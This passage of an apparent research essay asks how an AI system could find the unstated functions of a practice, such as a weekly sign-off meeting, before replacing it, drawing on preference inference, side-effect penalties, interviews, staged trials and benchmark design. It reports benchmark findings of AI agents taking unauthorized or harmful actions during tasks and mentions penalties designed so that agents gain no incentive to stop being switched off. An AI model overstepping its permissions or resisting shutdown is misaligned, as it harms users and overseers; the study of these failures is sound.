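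But the calculation then recovers whatever makes practices last. Suppose a ceremony has survived for ten generations and has four equally likely explanations. The survival rates below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Chance of lasting one generation | Chance of lasting ten | Probability, given that it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps the group survive | 0.95 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Powerful elders enforce it | 0.95 | 0.60 | 39% |
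| It is harmless, and people copy it out of habit | 0.90 | 0.35 | 22% |
| It is harmful, and nobody enforces it | 0.60 | 0.01 | Under 1% |

The ceremony's age almost rules out the last explanation, but raises the probability of the first only from 25 to 39 percent. More generations wouldn't show whether the ceremony survives because it helps or because it is enforced, since both explanations predict the same survival. An investigator would need other evidence, such as what happened in villages where the elders lost their power.

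We can infer that a practice helped a group from the fact that it persisted only if we assume that practices lasted because the groups that had them did better. To conclude that the practice is valuable, we also have to assume that what helped the group was good for its members by their own standards. A custom of raiding neighbours could help a group expand while making most of its members' lives worse. Bali's planting schedules are a more favourable case, at least in the simulation where farmers copied neighbours with better harvests. Farmers want good harvests, so selection there favoured something they valued.

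Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reject a similar shortcut for individuals, which is to reinterpret people's apparent mistakes as behaviour that was sensible in the environment where humans evolved. They argue that this wrongly assumes people share evolution's goals.

Selection therefore fixes only part of the problem with this inference. Even if a practice has outlasted its rivals without anyone enforcing it, its survival can't show which of its effects mattered or whether anyone today would miss them.

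### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann also found a problem that arises even when people act deliberately. To infer preferences from behaviour, an observer needs to know how people turn preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process the planner, p. It takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

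For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. All of these accounts fit Alice's untrodden carpet perfectly:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the carpet clean | She picks the best option |
| Nothing at all | She takes the path whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she is doing | She picks the best option |
| To walk on the carpet | She always picks the worst option |

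More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can predict everything Alice would do. Interviewing her doesn't solve the problem, since her answers are also behaviour. If a robot has to act without further assumptions, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't work here, though scientists often choose this way between theories that fit the data equally well. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The middle two accounts in the table need little more than a description of what Alice does, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the last row, takes only a few extra instructions, so an account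 and its opposite are about equally simple. This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that the account we would consider sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system needs such assumptions too, and can't get them from observation alone. One example is Shah and colleagues' rule that Alice usually picks the better option.

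A system that assumes people already act well can misread what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that existing methods may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people are learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such a learner's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a bad enough model of people, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

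It seems reasonable to assume that people are not trying to ruin their own carpets, but inferring latent functions requires a different assumption. An AI system could know exactly why people attend the rain ceremony and still not know how much they would mind losing a benefit they have never noticed. It would have to estimate how much they would value that benefit if they knew about it.

### Penalising side effects instead

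If a system can't tell which parts of the world matter, it could try to disturb all of them as little as possible. Researchers have developed penalties for side effects that don't require any list of functions. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state),

where the baseline is a state to compare with, d measures how far the agent has departed from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

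Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, compared with the baseline. Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room with one vase, which is intact or broken, making four states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes six unreachable, a penalty of 0.75. The agent therefore has a reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first. A simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would give the maximum penalty after the first vase was broken.

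*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. For each goal in an auxiliary set, the agent compares how well it could do after the action with how well it could do after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the total it could achieve after doing nothing. Suppose there are two such goals, and the agent could score 10 and 6 on them after doing nothing, but 4 and 5 after pushing a crate into a corner. The differences are 6 and 1, so the penalty is 7/16, or about 0.44, before the agent multiplies it by a strength λ.

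The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five of these goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a test with a crate. An action that destroys options tends to interfere with many goals at once, including the correct one that nobody wrote down. Their full method passed all five grid tests. An ordinary agent failed three, for instance by pushing the crate into a corner where it couldn't be recovered.

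The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Agents that used the world's starting state as the baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world irreversibly by eating it. This happened with both relative reachability and attainable utility as the measure. An AI system with this baseline might similarly stop an office's staff from abolishing a form they were entitled to abolish.

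Comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent had never acted causes a different problem. Some agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed because that would have happened without them. Both teams avoid these problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing is not always safe. On a winding road, it would make a car crash and spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so a penalty based on this comparison would not discourage the car from spilling it.

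Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah and colleagues' method to interfere as the sushi agents did, because it also relies on the starting state. They did not test this, and the toy train example gives some reason to doubt it, because the robot in that example learned to place no value on where the train was.

### Side-effect penalties in current AI agents

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, which is impossible outside small simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says such measures remain limited to simple settings the agent can observe completely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation mathematically to settings an agent can observe only in part. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents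 mostly in evaluations, although some tools now block hard-to-reverse actions as an agent works.

AI agents still take unauthorized or harmful actions while carrying out tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent did something it had no permission to do, such as changing the wrong item. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents averaged over 95.1 percent accuracy on their tasks but completed only 37.0 percent without unintended harm. Those tasks were curated, so the result doesn't measure the rate of harm in everyday work. Both benchmarks count only harms that their designers could define in advance, so they don't measure the loss of a latent function.

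### How a penalty can protect a harmful practice

Even an agent that could calculate these penalties perfectly would protect bad arrangements along with good ones. Suppose a town has a monthly gathering that keeps neighbours on good terms, an unnoticed benefit worth 5. It also has a permit that lets officials collect bribes, an unnoticed harm of 5. Abolishing either practice would improve the stated objective by 2, and nobody could restore the practice afterward. Each practice can be present or gone, so there are four states. Removing either practice makes two of them unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 in both cases.

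With β = 6, the penalty for removing either practice is 3 and the gain is 2, so the agent keeps both. With β = 2, the penalty is only 1, so the agent abolishes both. No value of β gives the agent a reason to keep the gathering and abolish the permit, because the penalty depends on how many states are lost, regardless of how good they were. A penalty strong enough to stop China from exterminating sparrows in 1958 could also have stopped it from exterminating disease-carrying rats.

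The penalty can also miss real losses. The version of relative reachability that ignores how long it takes to reach a state penalises only irreversible changes. Balinese farmers could return to their old planting schedules, so abandoning them would have incurred little or no penalty for the schedules themselves, even though several harvests were poor in the meantime. Turner and colleagues' measure is sensitive to reversible changes too, but it would also penalise improvements, because it counts any change in what the agent could achieve. They chose this so that an agent would have no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

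Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. The agent could then treat the gathering and the permit differently, provided the people giving feedback knew what each did.

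## How could an AI system search for unstated functions before a replacement?

An AI system that can question people, read records and run trials can learn more about a practice than one that sees only how the world is arranged now. Suppose a company makes hospital beds at ten plants. At seven of them, eight people from design, purchasing, production and safety meet for an hour every Thursday to sign off changes to the product. An AI scheduler, whose objective is to get changes approved faster and with fewer staff hours, finds that the meeting passes 95 percent of changes without discussion. It proposes to abolish the meeting and send each change directly to the people who have to approve it. Before the company agrees, the system could look for other things the meeting does:

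1. Describe the practice and everyone it touches.
2. List candidate functions.
3. Work out what each candidate predicts.
4. Gather evidence.
5. Try a staged removal, which withdraws the practice in a few places, reversibly.
6. Check whether the replacement does the same work.

Interviewing, observation, comparison between sites and phased withdrawal are established methods. Researchers have also begun to test AI systems as interviewers and hypothesis generators. An AI system could combine these methods in one search before a replacement, but this is only a proposal.

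### Describing the meeting and listing what it might do

More people depend on the meeting than the eight listed on the calendar. A buyer phones suppliers afterwards, the night shift reads the minutes, and junior designers sit at the back. The system should trace the meeting's inputs and outputs at least two steps in each direction, because losses can fall on people who take no part, like the Indian villagers who lost informal credit without ever borrowing from the new lender.

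Official documents will probably leave out much of what a practice does. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites a survey of 2,303 instruction files that programmers wrote for AI agents. Only 14.5 percent of the files specified governance and security constraints.

The system can generate candidate functions by asking what each person on the list would have to do differently if the meeting disappeared. It should look for harms as well as benefits, and write down what it would expect to find if each candidate were real before it looks at the data.

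| Candidate | What we would see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting exposes clashes between departments | Without it, plants reverse more changes, mainly those that affect two departments | Reversals are no more common, or are equally common for all changes |
| It gives designers a weekly deadline | Drawings arrive in a rush on Wednesdays | Drawings arrive evenly through the week |
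| It teaches junior designers what other departments will refuse | Juniors who attend improve faster than similar juniors who don't | Both groups improve equally |
| It lets the head of production block rivals (a dysfunction) | Production refuses more changes in the meeting than in writing | The refusal rates are the same |

The last column matters because people and language models tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this tendency in language models trying to guess a hidden rule. It compares how many of their tests fit their current guess with how many do not.

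Some automated systems generate only hypotheses that they can test immediately. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives a language model a summary of a dataset and a description of the tests that a second agent can run on it. This restriction saves effort, but if the company keeps no records on junior designers, a system built this way would never generate the hypothesis that the meeting trains them. The company should keep such hypotheses on the list and start collecting the data needed to test them.

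### What interviews can find

Interviews are the easiest way to find functions that somebody already knows about. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small AI model. The model asked an average of 31 questions, compared with the humans' 14, and obtained 65 percent more text. Coders rated the answers about equally specific, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate human advantage. Five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer skipped questions, while none of the 21 with a human did. At the bed company, people might skip the question about who uses the meeting to avoid blame.

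An interviewer can ask many questions and still miss the right one. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven language models interviewed a simulated client who wanted a website and had left out some requirements. The best model uncovered only 32 percent of them, and the models found almost none that concerned visual style. By contrast, the agent in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) achieved 94.9 percent recall when it questioned simulated employees to reconstruct the description of a database table. That agent could identify what was missing from the description and keep asking until it was complete. A search for unstated functions is more like the website interview, but harder, because the simulated client had all the answers, while people may not know what functions their practices serve.

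People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people gave plausible but false explanations of why they preferred one item to another. "What did you do the last time the meeting was cancelled?" is therefore a better question than "What is the meeting for?" An answer about a particular week is easier to check and doesn't require the speaker to have a theory of the meeting. But even a good interview can't establish that the meeting causes a benefit, and it is unlikely to reveal a function that nobody has noticed.

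### What observation and records can find

Observation can reveal what people do but don't mention. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child had made a mathematics mistake, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert tutor. The model wrote guidance based on what the experts did. Other guidance came from interviews with four expert tutors. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then replied to new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

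| Guidance that novices received | Average score below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| From the model, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| From the model, with the conversations | −0.09 |

The model's guidance was better than guidance from the interviews only when the model had seen the experts at work. The advantage was clear for caring but not for usefulness. Acknowledging the child's effort was an instruction in the model's guidance but only one option among many in the framework from the interviews. Since a language model did the scoring, some of this advantage may reflect how language models score caring, though the findings held across models from different companies. The study is encouraging for finding unspoken habits, but it does not show that a model can work out which habits matter, because the researchers had already chosen the outcomes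 to score.

At the bed company, the system could study recordings of the meeting, with the staff's consent. It might notice that the buyer and the production planner always talk for five minutes after the others leave. It could not tell from the recordings whether they would find another time to talk.

Event logs, the time-stamped records that software keeps, cover many more weeks than an observer can. They might show that most drawings arrive on Wednesday afternoon, which would fit the deadline candidate. But designers may wait until Wednesday only because nobody looks at drawings before Thursday. The logs also contain nothing about the five-minute conversation, so a lack of evidence in them is little reason to think the conversation has no function.

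### Comparisons, interruptions and simulations

Three plants have never held the meeting, which lets the company compare plants with and without it. Suppose last year's records show the following reversals:

| | Changes affecting one department | Changes affecting two departments | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with the meeting | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Plants without it | 12 of 600 (2%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

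Most of the meeting's large apparent benefit in the last column arises because the plants without it make more changes that affect two departments, which are riskier everywhere. Among those changes, the gap between the two groups of plants is 3 percentage points, which could be chance because the plants that meet made only 100 of them. The pattern fits the first candidate but is weak evidence for it. The plants may also differ in ways that no one recorded, including whatever led three of them never to start the meeting.

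Past interruptions avoid some of this problem because they let the system compare a plant with itself. Suppose a strike stopped the meeting at one plant for six weeks. If reversals rose during those weeks and fell once the meeting resumed, that would support the first candidate. But the strike would also have slowed production and removed experienced staff. People who expect an interruption to end can also postpone difficult changes, so the system should check whether an unusual number of these changes came afterwards. A video-conferencing outage would be a cleaner test because it disrupts less other work, but it would probably be too short to reveal much.

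A simulation can replay last year's changes through the new scheduler and show how much sooner it would have approved each one, but it cannot show how designers would behave without the meeting unless someone has already modelled that behaviour. Sönmez faced this problem when he proposed a new method for assigning students to Turkish universities. Officials ran it on the 1997 applications, found that every student would have received the same place as under the existing method, and kept that method. But students had written those applications under the old rules and might have applied differently under the new ones. Sönmez had no field evidence that they would have, so the officials may have been right about that year.

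### Plausible stories about functions that do not exist

The main risk of using language models in the search is that they can produce a plausible purpose for almost any practice. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), five models had to explain series of numbers. On average, they described random series as random only about 13 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt, but over three quarters of the time when the prompt allowed that answer. A search should therefore tell the model that a practice may do nothing beyond its stated purpose. Even so, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested were more prone than people to see relationships that were not there.

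Models are also better at accepting true causal claims than at rejecting false ones. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 hypotheses. Most accepted all the true ones, but the models rejected only 17 to 50 percent of the false ones. These percentages are rough because there were so few hypotheses, but even the best rate would let many false candidates through in a long list. If the system generates 20 candidate functions for the meeting and four are real, a model that accepts all four and rejects half of the other 16 will accept 12 candidates, eight of them false.

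Generating more candidates would make this worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which is about explaining language models' behaviour, argues that the important skill is telling hypotheses apart. It examines several odd behaviours with known causes and finds that someone could plausibly have guessed those causes from the behaviour alone. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) adds that a convincing reason for someone's decision may have nothing to do with how they made it.

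One remedy is to leave the final judgement to ordinary program code instead of the language model. The agent in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) uses a model to look for causal hypotheses in data, but code adjusts for confounders, the outside factors that could explain a pattern, and runs the final checks. This should reduce false alarms, but the agent still missed 172 of the hypotheses that the researchers had planted.

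### Requiring a quotation for every rule

A second safeguard is to make the model show its evidence. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for unwritten rules that AI customer-service agents should follow. In one example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. Nothing in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions restricted changes to the reservation's owner.

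AgenTest takes candidate rules from the instructions, the tool descriptions and a language model's general knowledge. For each rule from the instructions, the model must quote a passage that supports it, and the program checks the quotation against the text. The model then rereads the passages it has not quoted to look for missed rules. A rule from general knowledge has no supporting passage to quote, so the model must instead point to the data field, tool setting or sentence that defines each concept in the rule, and the program confirms that the item exists.

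This produced 551 detailed rules, and reviewers judged 88 percent of them correct. All the rules from tool descriptions were correct, as were 91.2 percent of those from the instructions and 80.6 percent of those from general knowledge. Thirty of the 66 incorrect rules, such as a ban on post-office-box addresses, had no support in their source.

The system should not discard a candidate function just because it cannot find a quotation that states it. When Quan and colleagues tested agents built on two models, 45 of the 89 rules that one set of agents broke, and 44 of the 121 that the other broke, did not appear in the instructions or tool descriptions. Similarly, if the sign-off meeting has a latent function, no document will state it. The system should have to quote or cite the observations behind each candidate, such as an email in which a buyer stops an order after hearing about a new design,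 and treat the function itself as an inference until somebody tests it.

### Withdrawing the meeting in a few places

A staged removal gives stronger evidence than records because the company decides where the meeting stops. It could pick two of the seven plants at random, suspend the meeting there for twelve weeks, then restore it. All seven should record reversals, delays, near misses and refused changes for several months beforehand. If reversals rise at the two plants when the meeting stops, fall when it returns, and stay level at the other five, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

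The trial also has to be reversible in practice. The two plants should keep the Thursday hour free and the attendee list current, since it may be hard to reassemble eight busy people once other appointments have filled the hour. The company should decide in advance what would end the trial early. It should also ask about problems at the other plants and among suppliers.

A trial that finds no harm can still mislead. Suppose a production planner at each plant phones the other departments every Friday, and either the calls or the meeting is enough to catch a clash. Reversals per 100 changes would then look like this:

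| | Planner makes calls | Planner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting held** | 2 | 2 |
| **No meeting** | 2 | 9 |

Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other compensates, as with a pair of kidneys. A scheduler that tested each separately would classify both as useless, but removing both would more than quadruple the number of reversals.

To find practices that cover for each other, the system can measure effort as well as results. If the planner's calls rise from ten a week to twenty when the meeting stops, the planner is probably making up for the missing meeting. The company could also briefly suspend both the meeting and the calls at one plant, with extra checks in place. Even ten practices make 45 pairs, so the company could not test every combination and should start with pairs that involve the same people or information. Quan and colleagues found a similar gap in their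 own tests, which checked one rule at a time. Most of the violations that those tests missed and other methods caught arose when a customer pursued several goals in one conversation.

Some effects take longer than twelve weeks to appear. Juniors who miss a dozen meetings may make no more mistakes than before, and the damage might show only when they become senior designers. Experienced staff would also still know from years of earlier meetings whom to call. The trial would measure how well the plant manages while that knowledge lasts, which is a poor guide to how it will manage after half the staff have changed.

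Rare effects are just as easy to miss. If the meeting prevents one serious safety error per plant every five years, there is about a 91 percent chance that no such error will occur when two plants go without it for twelve weeks. Near misses are more common, so they may give an earlier warning.

Other effects appear only when the change reaches everyone. Suppose all the plants share a steel supplier. If two plants stop coordinating their orders, the supplier can handle an occasional unexpected order, but it may not be able to handle them from all seven. Likewise, a single Balinese subak could change its planting date without causing a water shortage, but a whole watershed could not. The company can reduce this risk by expanding the trial from two plants to four and then to seven, measuring at each stage. It still won't see the full effect until the last plant has changed, so it needs to be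 able to restore the meeting even then. Whether such a long trial is worthwhile depends on how likely the result is to change the decision.

### Checking what the scheduler supplies instead

Suppose the evidence supports the first candidate (catching clashes), counts against the deadline and the blocking, and leaves the training of juniors unresolved. The company can now ask how the scheduler would handle clashes and training. The scheduler could flag any two open changes that involve the same part, which might catch clashes better than a tired committee. But it would miss a clash that depends on something outside its database, such as a supplier's plan to close a factory. For those cases, the buyer and the planner could keep a ten-minute call. A monthly review of refused changes might teach juniors what they used to learn by sitting in on the committee.

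These are candidate functional alternatives until they pass the same test as the meeting. If suspending the meeting caused more reversals of changes that affect two departments, running the scheduler with its warnings should bring the number of reversals back down.

The company also has to check how the scheduler gets its results. In tests by Quan and colleagues, about 60 percent of the conversations in which an agent broke a rule left no sign of it in the final state of the database. Similarly, every change at the bed company could have four valid approvals even if nobody in purchasing had opened the drawing, and the reversals would come later.

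### A precedent in Boston's schools

Economists who redesign public institutions have faced much the same problem without AI. Sönmez's minimalist market design is meant for outsiders who may not know what every part of an institution does. He applies Chesterton's fence by changing only what is "clearly broken" by the standards of the people who run and use the institution.

His best-documented example is how Boston assigned children to public schools. Until 2005, each school first considered the children who had ranked it first, then those who had ranked it second, and so on. A child who missed a place at a popular first choice fell behind everyone who had ranked the next school first. Parents therefore had good reason to hide their real preferences, and an organised group of them met to discuss tactics. The city also used these lists to judge how popular its schools were.

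Sönmez and his colleagues proposed replacing only the assignment rule. Children would keep their priority for living near a school or having a sibling there. The new rule, deferred acceptance, makes each school's offers provisional. A child rejected by one school can apply to the next and displace someone with lower priority, so ranking a favourite first doesn't hurt the child's chances at other schools. The economists analysed past applications for the city, a task force spent nine months on the question, and the school committee adopted the rule in 2005.

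The economists had also offered another rule, which let children trade their priorities. It could give more of them a school they preferred, and the task force recommended it. Officials rejected it, partly because sibling priority was meant to let brothers and sisters attend the same school, and they did not want families to trade that priority for a place at another school. A search could likewise show people a specific replacement and ask what is wrong with it, which may bring out purposes that a general question would miss.

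Even this careful reform contained an oversight about the order in which seats were filled. Since 2000 the city had reserved half the seats at each school for children who lived nearby, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice. The new software treated each school as two halves and considered nearby children for the reserved half before the other half. Suppose 100 nearby children and 100 from elsewhere apply for 100 seats, and the two groups have equally good lottery numbers.

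| How the school fills its seats | Nearby children | Children from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery only, no reserved seats | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved seats first, then open seats | 50 | 50 |
| Open seats first, then reserved seats | 75 | 25 |

If the reserved seats are filled first, the nearby children with the best lottery numbers take them. The remaining nearby children have worse numbers and lose all the open seats to children from elsewhere, so the reservation has no effect.

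Sönmez and his colleagues discovered this years later, when they reran the city's assignments without any neighbourhood priority and got almost the same results. Sönmez does not know whether the software before 2005 had the same flaw, so we can't be sure that the reform caused the loss. The superintendent decided that keeping the priority would mislead parents, and the city dropped it in 2013. Until then, the written policy had still promised half the seats to nearby children, so anyone who compared the old rules with the new ones would have found the priority intact. Rerunning a single year's assignments without it could have shown that it had almost no effect.

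## How could that search be tested?

An AI system might report that the Thursday meeting at the bed company catches clashes between departments, and the company might learn only years later whether that was true. To judge how far to trust such a system, examiners have to test it on practices whose functions they know and it does not. No published benchmark appears to test this ability directly. Four proposed kinds of test, which borrow from existing research, could do so: simulated societies with planted functions, historical decisions, old software with hidden tests, and forecasts made before real replacements.

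### What to measure

A system that searches for unstated functions (a detector, for short) can fail in several ways, so a single score would hide too much.

| Measure | What examiners would check |
|---|---|
| Functions found | The share of real unstated functions that the detector names |
| False alarms | The share of practices without an unstated function for which it claims one |
| Calibration | Whether about 70 percent of the claims it gives a 70 percent probability are true |
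| Cost | Staff hours, computing and disruption from trials |
| Preservation | How much of the function survives once the replacement is in place |

The examiners need strict rules for what counts as finding a function, because an answer like "it builds trust" fits almost any practice in which people meet. A claim should name the benefit, who receives it, and a measurable change that would follow if the practice stopped.

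Suppose a detector gives each of ten claims a 90 percent probability and only six are true. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. The detector scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33, while giving every claim 60 percent would have scored 0.24. A detector can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which practices to protect. For example, if a fifth of all practices have unstated functions, it could give every practice a 20 percent probability.

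Preservation needs a comparison between three arrangements:

share preserved = (new practice with the detector's advice − new practice without it) / (old practice − new practice without it).

For example, suppose the Hopi group meets on ten days a year with the rain ceremony, two days with only an irrigation scheme, and eight days with irrigation and a seasonal market. The market then restores (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 75 percent, of the meeting days that would be lost with irrigation alone. Examiners should also report how much water or labour the market uses, since a detector could preserve every meeting by advising against any change.

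### How rare functions produce mostly false findings

Suppose a company examines 200 practices with a detector that finds 80 percent of unstated functions and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the practices that have none. The reliability of its findings depends on how many of the practices have such functions.

| | 40 practices have functions | 10 practices have functions |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 32 | 8 |
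| False findings | 16 | 19 |
| Share of findings that are true | 67% | 30% |
| Functions missed | 8 | 2 |

If following up each finding takes two weeks, the company spends three weeks per real function in the first case and almost seven in the second. A better detection rate would hardly help when functions are rare. Finding all ten would still leave 19 false findings, so only 34 percent of findings would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent would raise that share to 68 percent, even at the original detection rate.

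Examiners can also make a detector look good by choosing an unrepresentative set of practices. If half of the 200 had functions, the same detector would produce 80 true findings and 10 false ones, so 89 percent of its findings would be true. Reports should therefore give the detection and false-alarm rates separately. A company can then use them to estimate what share of its own practices have functions. If the detector flags 48 of the 200, or 24 percent, the estimate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20 percent. This works only if both rates are the same in the company as in the test.

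Measuring false alarms requires many controls, meaning practices that do nothing beyond their stated purpose. A test made up only of famous failures has no controls, so a detector that always predicted disaster would get a perfect score.

### What removing parts of a microchip revealed

Researchers can test a method on a system they already understand before trusting it on one that nobody understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know what every part of this processor does, so Jonas and Kording could compare the methods' results with what each part actually does.

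One method was to remove a part and see what stopped working, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. The researchers removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

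Each transistor on the chip helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and none is specialised for a game. If only Donkey Kong needed a particular transistor, that is because it happened to use an operation while starting that the other games did not. A removal experiment can therefore show correctly that a part is necessary for something and still suggest the wrong account of what the part does. Similarly, a company that stopped a meeting and saw more faults in one type of bed might conclude that the meeting was for that bed, when the meeting had caught any change that affected two departments.

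The 1,565 transistors that made no difference may still have a function. The simulation only started the games, so a transistor needed only later in play, or only by another program, would have seemed to do nothing.

The experiment is more useful for deciding whether to remove a part than for understanding the chip. It shows which transistors to leave alone if you want to play Donkey Kong. But it would not help you design a substitute or predict which transistors a fourth game would need. A company that replaces its meeting needs a substitute that will still work for next year's products.

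Other methods also gave misleading results. Jonas and Kording singled out five transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip got some connections right and others wrong, and nobody could have told which were right without the chip's design.

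Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain. It also differs from a society, because people, unlike transistors, compensate when an arrangement disappears. But the chip should have been the easier case, since it is small and predictable and researchers can change any part of it. Failure on an easy case is a good reason to doubt a method, though success would only be a reason to try it on something harder.

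### Simulated societies with planted functions

*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by DARPA, the American military's research agency, that tested social scientists in this way. Four teams built simulated worlds about city life, finance, disaster response and international conflict. Separate research teams tried to work out what caused what in each world by requesting data, interviews and experiments. A third group passed every message between builders and researchers so that no hints leaked. The answer key was a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the simulation used the first to calculate the second.

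*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two teams that completed the whole programme found between 0 and 27 percent of the causal links, depending on the simulated world and the round. Between 0 and 43 percent of the links they proposed were real. More data did not clearly help, since a third team that received everything the simulations had recorded did as well or better in two worlds but worse in another.

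The teams were much better at recommending policies than at explaining the worlds. In the second round, every recommendation that either team made for the simulated city fell within the acceptable range, though the teams had found only 11 and 12 percent of its causal links. Examiners therefore need to measure detection directly instead of inferring it from good recommendations.

A test of a detector could ask for less than a complete diagram:

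1. Builders create many small worlds, each with about ten practices. A few practices have a planted function, two cover for each other, and most do nothing beyond their stated purpose.
2. They remove each practice in repeated runs to confirm that the planted functions matter and the controls do not.
3. The detector receives each practice's stated purpose and a fixed budget for interviews, records and small trials.
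4. It submits its claims with probabilities, then designs a replacement.
5. The examiners run the world with that replacement and measure outcomes that the stated objective left out.

The ground truth comes from the program and the removal runs in step 2. One baseline is a team of human researchers with the same budget. Another is a language model given only each practice's description, which would show how many functions a detector could guess without investigating.

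The nearest existing benchmark shows why steps 1 and 2 matter. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models reports from a strategy game in which simulated civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. The models predicted the effects of changes to a saved game, such as adding money to a treasury. Some changes were placebos with little or no relevant effect, but the models altered their forecasts as much for these as for real changes. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models estimated the size of effects less accurately than if they had always predicted no effect. Most did predict the direction of real effects better than chance.

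Knowledge of the game helped. With tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13, where always predicting no effect scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is 0.39. A detector with good background knowledge of a field might therefore raise fewer false alarms. But CivWorldBench specifies each change in advance, so it does not test whether a model can discover a function that nobody has mentioned.

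Li and colleagues also found that several personality traits in the standard game had little or no effect on what the civilisations did, so they had to alter the game's code before they could fairly test whether models could infer those traits. Anyone who plants a function for a test could likewise plant one that has little or no effect, and a detector that correctly ignored it would then lose marks.

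The main threat to validity is that builders can plant only functions they have thought of, and a detector may learn their habits instead of how to search. The result can also depend on details of the simulation, as Janssen found for the model of Bali's rice terraces. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends disabling one mechanism at a time, including negative controls, and repeating runs with different random events and wording.

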